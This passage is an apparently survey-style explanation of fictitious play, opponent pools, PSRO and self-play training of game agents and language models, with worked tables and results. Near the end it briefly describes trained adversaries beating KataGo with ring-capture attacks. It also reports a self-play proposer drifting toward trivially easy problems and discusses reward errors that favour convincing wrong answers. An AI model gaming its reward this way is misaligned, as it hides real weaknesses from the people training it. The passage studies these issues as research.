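### Fictitious play

George W. Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951 as a way of solving games by simulation. In each round, both players choose the best response to the average of all the opponent's past moves. Let A be the payoff table and x_t the average after t rounds, a list of how often the player has chosen each move. The rule for the next round has two steps:

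1. Choose the move i with the highest payoff against the average, which is the largest entry of A·x_t.
2. Update the average to x_{t+1} = x_t + (e_i − x_t)/(t + 1), where e_i is a list with 1 for move i and 0 for every other move.

The step size 1/(t + 1) gives every round equal weight, so each new move changes the average less than the one before. In a symmetric game, two players who break ties the same way always make the same move, so one record is enough for both.

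Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, works out the case of rock-paper-scissors in which ties go first to rock, then to paper, then to scissors. The table shows the first ten rounds. A move's score is the total it would win against every move in the record, and the player next chooses the move with the highest score. The last column is the highest score divided by the number of rounds, which equals the exploitability of the average strategy.

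| Round | Move | Record: rock, paper, scissors | Scores: rock, paper, scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | −1, 1, 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | −2, 1, 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | Paper | 1, 3, 0 | −3, 1, 2 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Scissors | 1, 3, 1 | −2, 0, 2 | 0.40 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1, 3, 2 | −1, −1, 2 | 0.33 |
| 7 | Scissors | 1, 3, 3 | 0, −2, 2 | 0.29 |
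| 8 | Scissors | 1, 3, 4 | 1, −3, 2 | 0.25 |
| 9 | Scissors | 1, 3, 5 | 2, −4, 2 | 0.22 |
| 10 | Rock | 2, 3, 5 | 2, −3, 1 | 0.20 |

The moves never stop cycling, so the latest move alone is always fully exploitable. Rock is played once, then paper three times and scissors five times, followed by runs of 7, 9, 11 and so on. But each run is only two rounds longer than the one before, so it makes up a shrinking share of the record. After 900 rounds, the record contains 280 rocks, 300 papers and 320 scissors, and the exploitability of this average is about 0.02, even though the last 59 moves were all scissors. Whenever a run of scissors ends, the average's exploitability is exactly 2/(3√t), so halving the exploitability takes four times as many rounds.

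Averaging past strategies does not fix every cycling learner. It works in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where best response to the latest move produces rock, paper and scissors equally often. But suppose rock earns 2 points for beating scissors, while the other wins still earn 1. The strategy that never loses on average then plays paper half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. Best response to the latest move still cycles evenly, so its average stays at one third each, and an opponent who always plays rock wins a third of a point per game against that average. Fictitious play avoids this because each new move responds to the average of past moves. If that average is one third each, rock is the best response, and as rock's share of the average grows, paper does better, which pushes the average towards the right proportions.

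### What mathematicians have proved

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in every finite two-player zero-sum game, the players' average strategies under fictitious play approach a Nash equilibrium, regardless of how they break ties. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In these games, the equilibrium strategies are the minimax strategies.

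Her proof guarantees only a very slow rate of convergence. Researchers usually measure progress by the duality gap, the sum of what the two players could gain by switching to their best responses. If the players have m and n moves, the proof implies that the gap after t rounds is at most a constant times t^(−1/(m+n−2)). With ten moves each, the exponent is −1/18, so halving this bound takes 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate was t^(−1/2) in every game, as it is in rock-paper-scissors.

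*A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) disproved this conjecture with a simple game in which each player picks a number from 1 to n, and the first player wins a point from the second if the numbers match. The gap can shrink as slowly as t^(−1/n), but only if someone breaks ties in the most damaging way at each step. With a fixed order for breaking ties, this game follows Karlin's rate, so the counterexample does not disprove a weaker version of the conjecture.

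Wang disproved the weaker version with a game that has ten moves and no ties after the first round. The game combines three copies of rock-paper-scissors. Play stays in one copy for a long time, then moves to the next. The payoffs between copies cancel earlier progress, so play in each copy proceeds as if from the start. The gap shrinks only as t^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many rounds.

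*Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) constructs, for every whole number k from 2 upwards, a game with (k + 1)² − 5 moves in which the gap provably shrinks as t^(−1/k), again without ties after the first round. For k = 8, the game has 76 moves, and halving the gap takes 256 times as many rounds. Robinson's theorem guarantees convergence, but no fixed power of t bounds the gap in all games.

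These slow games are artificial, and fictitious play may converge much faster in ordinary ones. Simulations by Daskalakis and Pan suggested that it converges at Karlin's rate in games with random payoffs, and mathematicians have proved this rate for some generalized forms of rock-paper-scissors. Much of the slowness comes from moving in whole rounds, which lets a player keep repeating a move after it has stopped being useful. According to *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026), a version in which the average changes continuously converges much faster, at a rate of 1/t.

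Adding a little randomness to the scores before choosing the best response also helps, because the opponent can no longer predict the next move exactly. With the right amount of noise, the player's average payoff after t rounds is only about 1/√t below what the best fixed strategy would have earned, whatever the opponent does. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases a negotiation method for language models on this version, without further training. A second language model reads the earlier negotiations and imitates the opponent's average behaviour, and the negotiator tests several replies against this imitation before choosing one. The negotiator's results improved over repeated negotiations, while those of two models that only read the history mostly stayed the same.

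### Where fictitious play fails

Robinson's theorem doesn't extend to games in which one side's gain isn't the other's loss. Lloyd Shapley published a counterexample in 1964, a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 2 points, the loser gets 1, and both get nothing if they choose the same move.

Suppose the first player starts with rock and the second with scissors. The first player gets 2 points and has no reason to switch, but the second would get 2 instead of 1 by switching to paper, and eventually does. The first player then does better with scissors, the second answers with rock, and so on through all six combinations of different moves. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, each run of the same moves is only two rounds longer than the last, so its share of the record shrinks toward zero. In Shapley's game, each run is longer than the last by a roughly constant factor, so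 it always makes up a substantial share of the record, and the averages keep swinging forever.

The difficulty comes from mixing shared and opposed interests. Both players want to avoid choosing the same move but disagree about who should win. Fictitious play also converges when players' interests coincide completely. Negotiation mixes shared and opposed interests, so training a negotiator against the average of its past opponents has no general guarantee of reaching an equilibrium.

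### Averaging strategies in a sequential game

A poker strategy has to specify what to do in every situation that could arise, so there are far too many strategies to list in a table. Even tic-tac-toe has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ strategies that behave differently, according to Czarnecki and colleagues. *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) made fictitious play practical for such games by storing a probability for each move in each information state. An information state is everything a player knows at that point, including its own cards and the betting so far.

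The average of several strategies means picking one of them at random before each game and following it to the end. To turn this into a single set of probabilities, one has to take into account how often each strategy reaches a given situation. Suppose a poker player follows one of two plans, with equal chances:

- The cautious plan always raises at the start and always folds if the opponent raises again.
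- The stubborn plan raises only 10% of the time at the start but always calls if the opponent raises again.

An opponent who has just raised again is probably facing the cautious plan, because that plan reaches this situation ten times as often. The chance that the player calls is 0.5 × 0.1/(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 9%. Averaging the two plans equally at this point would give 50%, and an opponent who trained against that average would learn to expect far too many calls.

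In general, let π be the old average, β the new best response, and λ₁ and λ₂ their shares in the mixture, which add up to 1. Let x_π(u) be the probability that a player following π makes all of its own moves needed to reach information state u, and x_β(u) the same for β. The new average at u is

μ(u) = π(u) + w·(β(u) − π(u)), where w = λ₂x_β(u)/(λ₁x_π(u) + λ₂x_β(u)).

After t rounds of fictitious play, λ₁ is t/(t + 1) and λ₂ is 1/(t + 1). With this weighting, the method is equivalent to ordinary fictitious play on the table that is too large to write out, so Robinson's theorem applies. Heinrich and colleagues compared weighted and unweighted averaging in Leduc poker, using five runs of 400,000 rounds each. Weighted averaging reliably came much closer to an equilibrium, while the exploitability of unweighted averaging kept fluctuating.

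This exact version still has to go through every state of the game in each round. Fictitious self-play replaces both steps with learning from sampled games. It uses reinforcement learning to find an approximate best response to the opponents' average strategies, and supervised learning, which trains a model to imitate examples, to estimate the player's own average strategy.

The exact version did better in Leduc poker with its usual six cards but learned more slowly than the sampled version when the deck had 60. The difference was larger in a game based on the last betting round of Texas Hold'em, which has about ten million states but only about 4,000 information states. With realistic assumptions about the players' cards, fictitious self-play reached an exploitability of 0.11 in 30 seconds, while the exact version was still above 0.26 after 300 seconds. Sampling concentrates computation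 on situations that are likely to occur. Heinrich and colleagues left open whether convergence is guaranteed when each round has limited computation.

### Neural fictitious self-play

Heinrich and Silver's 2016 version uses two neural networks for each player. The best-response network estimates the value of each move, and the average network imitates the player's past best responses. Training repeats these steps:

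1. Before each hand, the player decides at random which network to use, choosing the best-response network 10% of the time and the average network otherwise.
2. It stores its moves and rewards in a memory of recent play, which trains the best-response network.
3. If it is using the best-response network, it also stores each situation and the chosen move in a long-term memory, which trains the average network.

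The long-term memory must represent the whole of training but can hold only a limited number of moves. Once it is full, each new move enters with a probability that falls over time and replaces a stored move chosen at random. This procedure, called reservoir sampling, gives every move in the player's history an equal chance of being in memory. It also produces the weighting described above, because a strategy that rarely reaches a situation adds few examples of that situation.

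The 10% setting is a compromise. If all players always used their average networks, they would produce no new best responses to imitate. If they always used their best-response networks, they would train against each other's latest strategies instead of their average ones.

In Leduc poker, this method reached an exploitability of 0.06, which the exact version typically needs about 1,000 full rounds to match. Heinrich and Silver then changed one part at a time. Training diverged when the long-term memory kept only recent moves, and progress stalled when the players used their best-response networks half the time.

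If the method always uses the best-response network, it becomes deep Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. The resulting strategy was highly exploitable. Heinrich and Silver also recorded the average of its past strategies, without letting it affect play, and that average was highly exploitable too. They attribute the failure to narrow, rapidly changing training data. The version of rock-paper-scissors with a double reward for rock has a similar problem, since averaging strategies afterwards doesn't help if none of them responded to the average.

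The larger test was two-player Limit Texas Hold'em, which the method learned without any prior knowledge of poker strategy. It played the three best programs from a 2014 competition and lost to all of them, by 52, 17 and 14 thousandths of a big blind (the larger compulsory bet) per hand. These losses were small, since a player who folds every hand loses 750 and strong human professionals win 40 to 60 in online games. Heinrich and Silver call the program competitive with superhuman ones. But they didn't measure its exploitability in this game, and close results against three opponents can't establish it.

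### Whether averaging is necessary

In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) found that neural fictitious self-play did no better than policy gradient methods. Policy gradient methods directly adjust the probability of each move and are the standard way of training language models by reinforcement learning. The study used 7,000 training runs on five games that were large enough to be realistic but small enough to compute exploitability exactly, including Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex with hidden moves. The result counts against the view, held by many researchers for years, that ordinary self-play was hopeless in games with hidden information and that they needed fictitious play or something similar.

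The successful methods gave a bonus for keeping the strategy random and limited how far it could change in one step. In rock-paper-scissors, the bonus pulls a player that favours rock back towards playing each move a third of the time, and the limit stops its opponent from switching entirely to paper at once. The latest strategy can then settle, so the method doesn't have to store or learn an average. But a constant bonus also pulls the strategy away from any equilibrium that isn't completely random.

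Fictitious play also takes a lot of compute, since each round requires at least approximately solving a new reinforcement learning problem. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that it did better in earlier comparisons partly because researchers hadn't tuned the simpler methods properly. Those methods need a larger bonus for randomness in these games than in single-player tasks.

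## Opponent pools in practice

Neural fictitious self-play needs an extra network to imitate a player's average strategy. Many training systems use the simpler method of saving copies of the player during training and drawing its opponents from this opponent pool. The pool can stop a player from forgetting how to beat its earlier versions. But it contains only strategies that training has already produced, and the player still learns from whatever reward the games give.

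### Saved checkpoints

Engineers call a saved copy of a network a checkpoint. Before each game, the system picks one at random to play the whole game. This gives the weighted average that fictitious play requires, without any calculation. The drawback is that storing and running the old networks takes memory.

Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, trained simulated robots this way in four games, including sumo wrestling and boxing. They saved a checkpoint of the player every 2,000 updates. The latest checkpoint was the opponent in 60% to 80% of the games, and the older ones shared the rest equally. If the latest checkpoint's share was 70%, each older one would play less than 1% of the games after 70,000 updates. A separate opponent for each of the 4,096 simultaneous games would have needed too much memory, so the researchers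 split the games into ten groups and gave each group one opponent at a time.

The final player won or drew more than half of its games against every checkpoint from its own run. A player that had cycled back to an earlier strategy would have lost heavily to some of them. But the test can't reveal a weakness that none of the checkpoints could exploit.

Giving the latest version a fixed share of games also departs from fictitious play, in which the newest strategy makes up less and less of the record. Suppose a learner in rock-paper-scissors has just switched to rock, and its pool gives 70% of games to that latest version and 10% each to older versions that play rock, paper and scissors. Paper earns the most of any move, 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so a learner that switches fully to the best response will keep cycling. Neural networks change gradually, and for them the pool can slow this cycling, because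 a change that loses to older versions lowers the player's reward in 30% of its games. Robinson's convergence theorem doesn't cover this procedure. Even if it did, it would apply to the average strategy, and these systems keep the latest one.

### Prioritised fictitious self-play

Drawing old opponents with equal probability wastes games on those the player already beats. Prioritised fictitious self-play draws an opponent more often if the player tends to lose to it. Oriol Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the method in 2019 for AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026), in *FootsiesGym*, use a version in which the weight of checkpoint i is

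wᵢ = √(1 − pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the current player's estimated win rate against it. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives the share of pool games that each checkpoint plays. The table works this out for a pool of three. The last column assumes, as in their experiment, that the player spends 80% of its games against its current self and only 20% against the pool.

| Win rate against checkpoint | Weight | Share of pool games | Share of all games |
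|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 16% | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 37% | 7.4% |
| 0.19 | 0.90 | 47% | 9.4% |

A checkpoint that the player always beats has a weight of zero. The square root makes the shares more even. Without it, the weights would be 1 − pᵢ and the shares would be 7%, 35% and 57%, so the player would get less practice against opponents it usually beats but could forget how to beat.

The system has to keep measuring the win rates, which takes extra games. McDonald and colleagues update them each time they save a checkpoint, and give every new checkpoint a starting win rate of 0.5. The resulting mix of opponents is no longer an average over past play, because it favours opponents the agent currently struggles to beat.

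### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II has hidden information and many strategies that counter one another. For example, an early attack can beat a player who invests in the economy but lose to one who prepares a defence. A single player's checkpoints may never include the strategy that would expose its weakness, so AlphaStar's designers trained other players to look for such strategies.

AlphaStar's league had three types of player. The main agents trained to beat everyone, including themselves and stored versions of all the league's players. The main exploiters trained against the current main agents and did not need to beat anyone else. The league exploiters looked for weaknesses shared across the whole league. Frozen copies of all three types joined the pool, so a main agent that had lost to an exploiter's trick kept facing that trick until it learned a reply. The designers also reset exploiters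 to a network trained on human games, so the exploiters could look for new attacks instead of refining old ones. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, the top league for human players.

An exploiter finds an agent's weaknesses during training, as a best-responding opponent does when researchers measure exploitability. Using exploiters also multiplies the compute needed, because each one is another learner to train.

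### Policy-space response oracles

Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, make the choice of opponents more systematic. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, describe the loop for a symmetric two-player zero-sum game:

1. Play all the stored policies (strategies) against each other and record the average payoffs in a table.
2. Solve this small game to find an equilibrium mixture, a set of probabilities with which to choose among the stored policies so that none of them can win on average.
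3. Train a new policy that does as well as possible against the mixture. The training method that produces it is called the oracle.
4. Add the new policy to the pool and repeat.

In rock-paper-scissors, starting from rock, the loop takes three rounds.

| Round | Pool | Equilibrium mixture | Best response | Payoff of best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Paper | Scissors | 1 |
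| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Any move | 0 |

Fictitious play was still slightly exploitable in this game after 900 rounds. PSRO is faster because it calculates the right proportions from the payoff table, while fictitious play builds them up one move at a time. The two methods run the same loop and differ only in how they weight the stored policies. PSRO becomes fictitious play if every stored policy gets equal weight, and ordinary self-play if the latest one gets all the weight.

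If the best response to the mixture wins nothing on average, no strategy can beat the mixture, and the loop has found an equilibrium of the whole game. This holds only if the oracle finds the best response. An oracle that searches badly can miss a winning policy and return one that wins nothing, so the loop appears finished before it has reached an equilibrium.

Hennes and colleagues tested this in matches of 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors, in which a player can look for patterns in the opponent's earlier throws. After 20 rounds of PSRO with a neural network as the oracle, they played the final mixture against 43 programs, most of them from past competitions. It lost by 109 points on average and by 423 to its toughest opponent, although a player that throws at random would break even with all of them. When a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote each best response as a computer program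 and revised the program if it lost, the final mixture won by 160 points on average and lost by 38 to its toughest opponent. Both versions used the same loop, so the difference must come mainly from the oracle.

### Why recent tests of pools disagree

McDonald and colleagues compared prioritised pools with ordinary self-play in Footsies, a simple fighting game in which each kind of move has a counter. A delay between choosing a move and making it forces players to predict some attacks instead of reacting to them. The researchers trained five players with each of four methods. Two were versions of PPO, a standard policy gradient algorithm, with different bonuses for randomness. The third, EMAgnet, pulled the player towards an average of its past weights, and the fourth used a prioritised pool of up to 16 checkpoints.

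In direct matches, the players trained with a pool beat those from every other method on average. The researchers then froze each player and trained three new opponents to exploit it. By this measure, the pool was significantly better than EMAgnet, but not significantly better than either version of PPO. The trained opponents won the most against EMAgnet, even though it beat both versions of PPO in direct matches.

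Training against a pool may help more in direct matches than against an opponent trained to exploit. Rival players with similar training probably resemble some of the pool's checkpoints, while an exploiter can play differently. The pool also supplied only a fifth of the games in the test, which limited how much difference it could make. With so few players per method, the test could have missed a modest advantage, and the researchers had tuned all the methods only lightly.

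The pool couldn't prepare players for a strategy that none of them had found. One special attack in Footsies requires a player to hold the attack button for 15 steps in a row and then release it while moving. Half of the six possible actions include an attack and a third are a plain move, so a player acting at random has a (1/2)¹⁵ × 1/3, or about 0.001%, chance of making the attack on a given try. Whichever method trained them, the players hardly ever used it, so their checkpoints gave them almost no practice against it.

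The pool did worse in a test on the card game Big 2. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026) trained PPO players against their current selves, against earlier checkpoints or against a scripted program called Smart. The table shows how often each player won against three copies of a scripted opponent. Equally good players would each win 25% of the time.

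| Opponents in training | Against random play | Against Greedy | Against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current self | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Earlier checkpoints | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

Training against Smart gave the worst results even against Smart, perhaps because a fixed opponent keeps producing the same few situations. Patwa suggests that playing old checkpoints wastes games on mistakes the player has already learned to punish. However, the top two rows differ by only 2.9 points against Smart, with a standard error of about 2.2, since each figure comes from 1,000 games played by a single trained player. A second learning algorithm produced the same order, with 32.5% for current self-play and 28.8% for checkpoints, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

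The two studies are compatible. Patwa's training took at most 13 hours on a laptop. At that stage, much of what a player learns probably helps against everyone, so it learns more from a recent opponent than from an old one. The test in Big 2 also used scripted opponents, which don't adapt, so it couldn't show whether the checkpoints had made the player harder to exploit. And Big 2 has four players, so even a perfect average over past play wouldn't guarantee breaking even.

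A pool should therefore help most late in training, in games where old strategies can still beat the current player, and when the player will face opponents that adapt to it. A designer can check the second condition with little compute by playing the current version against its old checkpoints. If it beats nearly all of them every time, a pool will add little.

### Language models as players

Choosing an opponent of the right strength is a separate problem from averaging over past opponents. Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, studied it with a seven-billion-parameter language model and six games, including Nim, Connect Four and Liar's Dice. The model played against itself, a random player or a search program at one of six strengths. Their method, SCO-PAL, then calculated how often the model went on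 to win after each move it had made in a given position, and trained it to prefer moves that had led to wins at least about half the time and to avoid the others.

Self-play produced the best model. Against a weak opponent most moves led to wins, and against a strong one most led to losses, so the model had few contrasts to learn from. The untrained model scored about 57% against random play but 5% against the strongest search program. Self-play's advantage didn't come from having more data, because duplicating examples from games against a weak search program to match the number from self-play made the results worse.

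SCO-PAL with self-play raised the model's average score against four test opponents from 32.2% to 50.1%. The model still lost every game of Nim to a strong search program, although a short rule gives perfect play. The main comparison used only one round of training, too few for cycling to appear. When the researchers continued for three rounds and used earlier versions as opponents, the score rose at first, then dipped slightly in the third round, which they attribute to overfitting. Each later round used just one earlier version, so the experiment doesn't test a pool of opponents.

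Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested averaging more directly, and without any training, in *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play*. A language model writes a strategy in words for each side of a game or negotiation. In each round, for each side, it summarises all the strategies it has written for the other side, then writes a best response to that summary. After four rounds, a summary of each side's own strategies becomes its final strategy. In a second version, the model responds only to the other side's latest strategy.

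To measure robustness, the researchers froze a strategy and let another model rewrite the opponent's strategy ten times to exploit the frozen one. The table shows the frozen strategy's lowest score for six of the 13 scenarios.

| Scenario | All past strategies | Latest strategy only |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 0.578 | 0.477 |
| Pig, a dice game | 0.449 | 0.268 |
| Breakthrough, a board game | 0.461 | 0.234 |
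| Negotiation | 0.393 | 0.148 |
| Blind auction | 0.469 | 0.500 |
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.125 | 0.469 |
| Average of all 13 | 0.421 | 0.374 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the clearest exception. In each round, a player earns more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. Responding to the latest strategy soon leads to constant defection, which nobody can exploit. A summary of the whole history can keep traces of earlier, more cooperative strategies, which an opponent can exploit. Without this scenario, the averages would be about 0.45 and 0.37, so the benefit of averaging would be larger.

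This fits the theory, since a player gains nothing from hedging when one strategy is best against everyone. Breakthrough fits less well. It has no hidden information, so exact best responses would converge without averaging, but a language model's written strategy is far from an exact best response. The summaries are also only a rough substitute for a mixture, because a true mixture follows one complete strategy in each game, while a summary may blend several into a compromise that matches none of them.

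### Pools of proposers

Proposers and solvers can each train against a pool of opponents. *PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) trained four teachers to write Python problems and four students to solve them. Each was a small set of extra weights attached to the same frozen seven-billion-parameter model. A teacher's reward was the common 1 − s, where s is its student's solve rate, and it lost a point if its program was invalid or gave inconsistent results. The system rated all eight and paired them using a version of prioritised fictitious self-play adapted to favour evenly matched opponents. Every ten steps, it replaced the lowest-rated teacher and student with altered or combined copies of higher-rated ones.

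Absolute Zero, used for comparison, has a single model that drifted towards easy problems, which it could write correctly and solve almost every time. By step 100, one of its programs only multiplied a number by three. The teachers' programs, by contrast, grew longer and more complex, and the students' solve rates rose and fell throughout training.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues interpret these swings in solve rates as an arms race, in which teachers find harder problems and students catch up, but cycling would also produce them. Greater program complexity isn't decisive either, since a teacher can make a program longer without making it more useful. Scores on outside tests are better evidence. The table gives the students' average percentages on three coding tests and seven mathematics tests.

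| System | Coding | Mathematics | All ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.9 | 32.3 | 38.8 |
| One model in both roles | 54.5 | 37.1 | 42.3 |
| One teacher and one student | 57.1 | 40.4 | 45.4 |
| Four of each | 58.9 | 39.8 | 45.5 |
| Eight of each, half as many steps | 56.8 | 36.4 | 42.5 |

A single teacher and student did almost as well as four of each, so most of the overall gain came from separating the roles. The pair also avoided drifting toward easy problems. On one test of recent programming-contest problems, the larger population's students averaged 27.4%, compared with 17.3% for the lone student, but they did slightly worse on the other two coding tests. The larger population also used far more total computation, since each of its eight members trained as much as the single model did.

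Another way to use history is to keep a memory of past questions. R-Zero penalises repetition only within a batch, so its proposer can return to questions from earlier iterations without penalty. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o whether each new question duplicated any of the three most similar earlier ones. The share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84% during training. They told GPT-4o to count two questions as duplicates if they needed the same core method, so these figures measure recurring types of question more than exact repeats.

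*R-Diverse* stores earlier questions and penalises new ones that resemble them. To detect similarity despite different wording, it has a model write a short program to solve each question, then compares the programs. Two puzzles that count legs, one about chickens and rabbits and another about different animals, would have nearly the same program. The solver also trains again on some earlier questions, which make up 30% of its data.

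The share of duplicates then fell from 59% to 53%. With the new system, a four-billion-parameter model's mathematics score rose in each of five iterations, from 42.6 to 52.6, while R-Zero's score had fallen back to 42.9 by the fifth. Without the memory, the new system reached only 49.6. Recurring questions therefore seem to explain part of R-Zero's decline, along with the wrong answer keys described earlier.

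The memory does not check whether a question makes sense. *R-Diverse* illustrates how its questions became more challenging with one example from the first iteration and one from the second. The first asks for the smallest positive whole number n such that n² has twice as many divisors as n. No such number exists, because a square always has an odd number of divisors and twice any whole number is even. The second asks for a perfect cube whose digits multiply to a perfect square and which isn't divisible by any prime below 10. The smallest answer is 1. *R-Diverse* still takes its answer keys from a majority vote, so even the impossible question could receive one.

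### Why a pool cannot correct a false reward

The limitation is easy to show with algebra. Suppose a player x meets pool members y₁ to yₙ with probabilities w₁ to wₙ. Let u(x, yᵢ) be the reward it deserves against yᵢ, and let b(x) be an error in the reward that depends only on the player's own behaviour, such as a bonus for wrong answers that sound convincing. The average reward is

w₁(u(x, y₁) + b(x)) + … + wₙ(u(x, yₙ) + b(x)) = w₁u(x, y₁) + … + wₙu(x, yₙ) + b(x),

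because the probabilities add up to 1. The error comes through in full, however large or varied the pool is. Errors that differ between opponents may partly cancel, but a judge that makes the same mistake every time won't produce errors of that kind.

Prioritised sampling can make matters worse. Suppose a solver faces three proposers, with solve rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0, and the third writes only impossible questions. The square-root rule gives them 16%, 35% and 49% of the solver's training. The method assumes that a player can learn from an opponent it can't beat, which is reasonable in chess but not for questions without an answer.

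Choosing evenly matched pairs, as *PopuLoRA* does, would avoid impossible questions but could favour ambiguous ones, whose solve rate can stay near 0.5 however good the solver becomes. *PopuLoRA* keeps out most ambiguous problems by running every program in a Python interpreter and rejecting those with inconsistent results. The paper leaves open whether its method would work with a weaker verifier.

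An opponent pool can therefore stop cycling only where something outside the pool certifies the outcomes. In a game the engine does this, so a loss to an old checkpoint is reliable evidence that the model has forgotten a skill.

### Superhuman Go programs and trained adversaries

Go meets this condition, but Go programs still have serious weaknesses, such as the one the ring-capture attack exploited in KataGo. The reward was correct in every training game, but KataGo's opponents were versions of itself, which apparently shared the weakness and so never exploited it. Adding more past versions of KataGo as opponents would probably not have helped, for the same reason that checkpoints in Footsies gave no practice against the special attack.

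The natural remedy is to train an exploiter from outside. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the original attack, tested whether this was enough by examining three defences. KataGo's developers had added positions from known attacks to its training. The researchers also alternated between training new adversaries and training the program to resist them, much as AlphaStar's league did with its exploiters, and they tried a different kind of neural network. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variants of the same ring capture, so the programs had learned to counter particular versions of it but not to defend a ring of stones in general.

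## Training language models on games, hand-written and generated

A Go program only has to play Go well, but researchers who train language models on games usually care more about whether the model also gets better at mathematics, logic or science questions. A game engine certifies only who won, so they have to measure any wider benefit separately. They also need more games than people have written. If a model writes the new ones, its mistakes can end up in the rules, and the training depends on those rules being reliable.

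### Three small games

Liu and colleagues built SPIRAL, a system that trains language models by self-play on three text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation. Kuhn poker uses a deck of three cards. Each player puts in a chip, receives one card and may bet one more chip. In Simple Negotiation, two players trade goods such as wood and gold, and each knows only its own value for each good. The player whose holdings gain more value wins.

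One seat often has an advantage, so the same result can mean different things in different seats. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average b for each seat in each game, and updates it after every result R:

b ← αb + (1 − α)R,

where α is a number between 0 and 1. The training step uses R − b in place of R. If the first player in tic-tac-toe has averaged 0.4, a win counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. The second player has then averaged −0.4, so a draw counts as 0.4. When the researchers left out this correction, the model gradually stopped writing down its reasoning, which shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its average score on reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

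The table shows average scores on eight tests, six in mathematics and two covering science and general knowledge. The middle column is for models that learned to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and did no self-play.

| Model | Before training | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
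| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The models practised no mathematics during self-play, so some of what they learned from the games carried over to it. But the three base models gained between 8 and 10.5 points, while the last two models, which their developers had already trained to follow instructions or to reason, gained 2.0 and 1.4. Part of the larger gains may therefore come from learning to reason step by step and mark a final answer clearly, which other kinds of training also teach.

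Results on games support this explanation. Across six games, three of them new to the model, Qwen3-4B-Base won 18.7% of the time against Gemini 2.0 Flash before training and 59.5% after. An ordinary instruction-tuned model won 57.6%. In the dice game Pig, which was not part of the training, the base model won 0.2% of its games, while every trained version won more than 97%. An increase that large seems to come more from learning to give legal answers than from learning strategy.

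Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 43.4, almost as high as training on all three games together. Kuhn poker is small enough to solve by hand, so the gain is very unlikely to have come from a long supply of increasingly hard positions.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the model learned general habits of reasoning. They used GPT-4.1 to look for such habits in 290 games and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. The same habits occur in both, but counting them can't show that the model's use of them in mathematics came from playing the games.

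### Self-play and fixed opponents

Liu and colleagues also trained models against fixed opponents to test whether the changing opponent mattered. Training collapsed against an opponent that moved at random. Models trained against Mistral-Small-3 or Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite improved for a while and then levelled off, and they gained less on reasoning tests than models trained by self-play.

| Training step | Win rate against fixed Gemini opponent | Self-play model against itself 16 steps earlier |
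|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

The researchers interpret the first column of win rates as a model learning to exploit a fixed opponent, and the second as steady improvement. The win rates alone don't support this. A model that was improving would also win more often against a fixed opponent, and its win rate against a recent copy of itself can't show progress. The scores on reasoning tests are better evidence that self-play helped more. SPIRAL always uses the current model as the opponent and has no opponent pool, so nothing in the method guards against cycling.

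### Rewarding reasoning as well as winning

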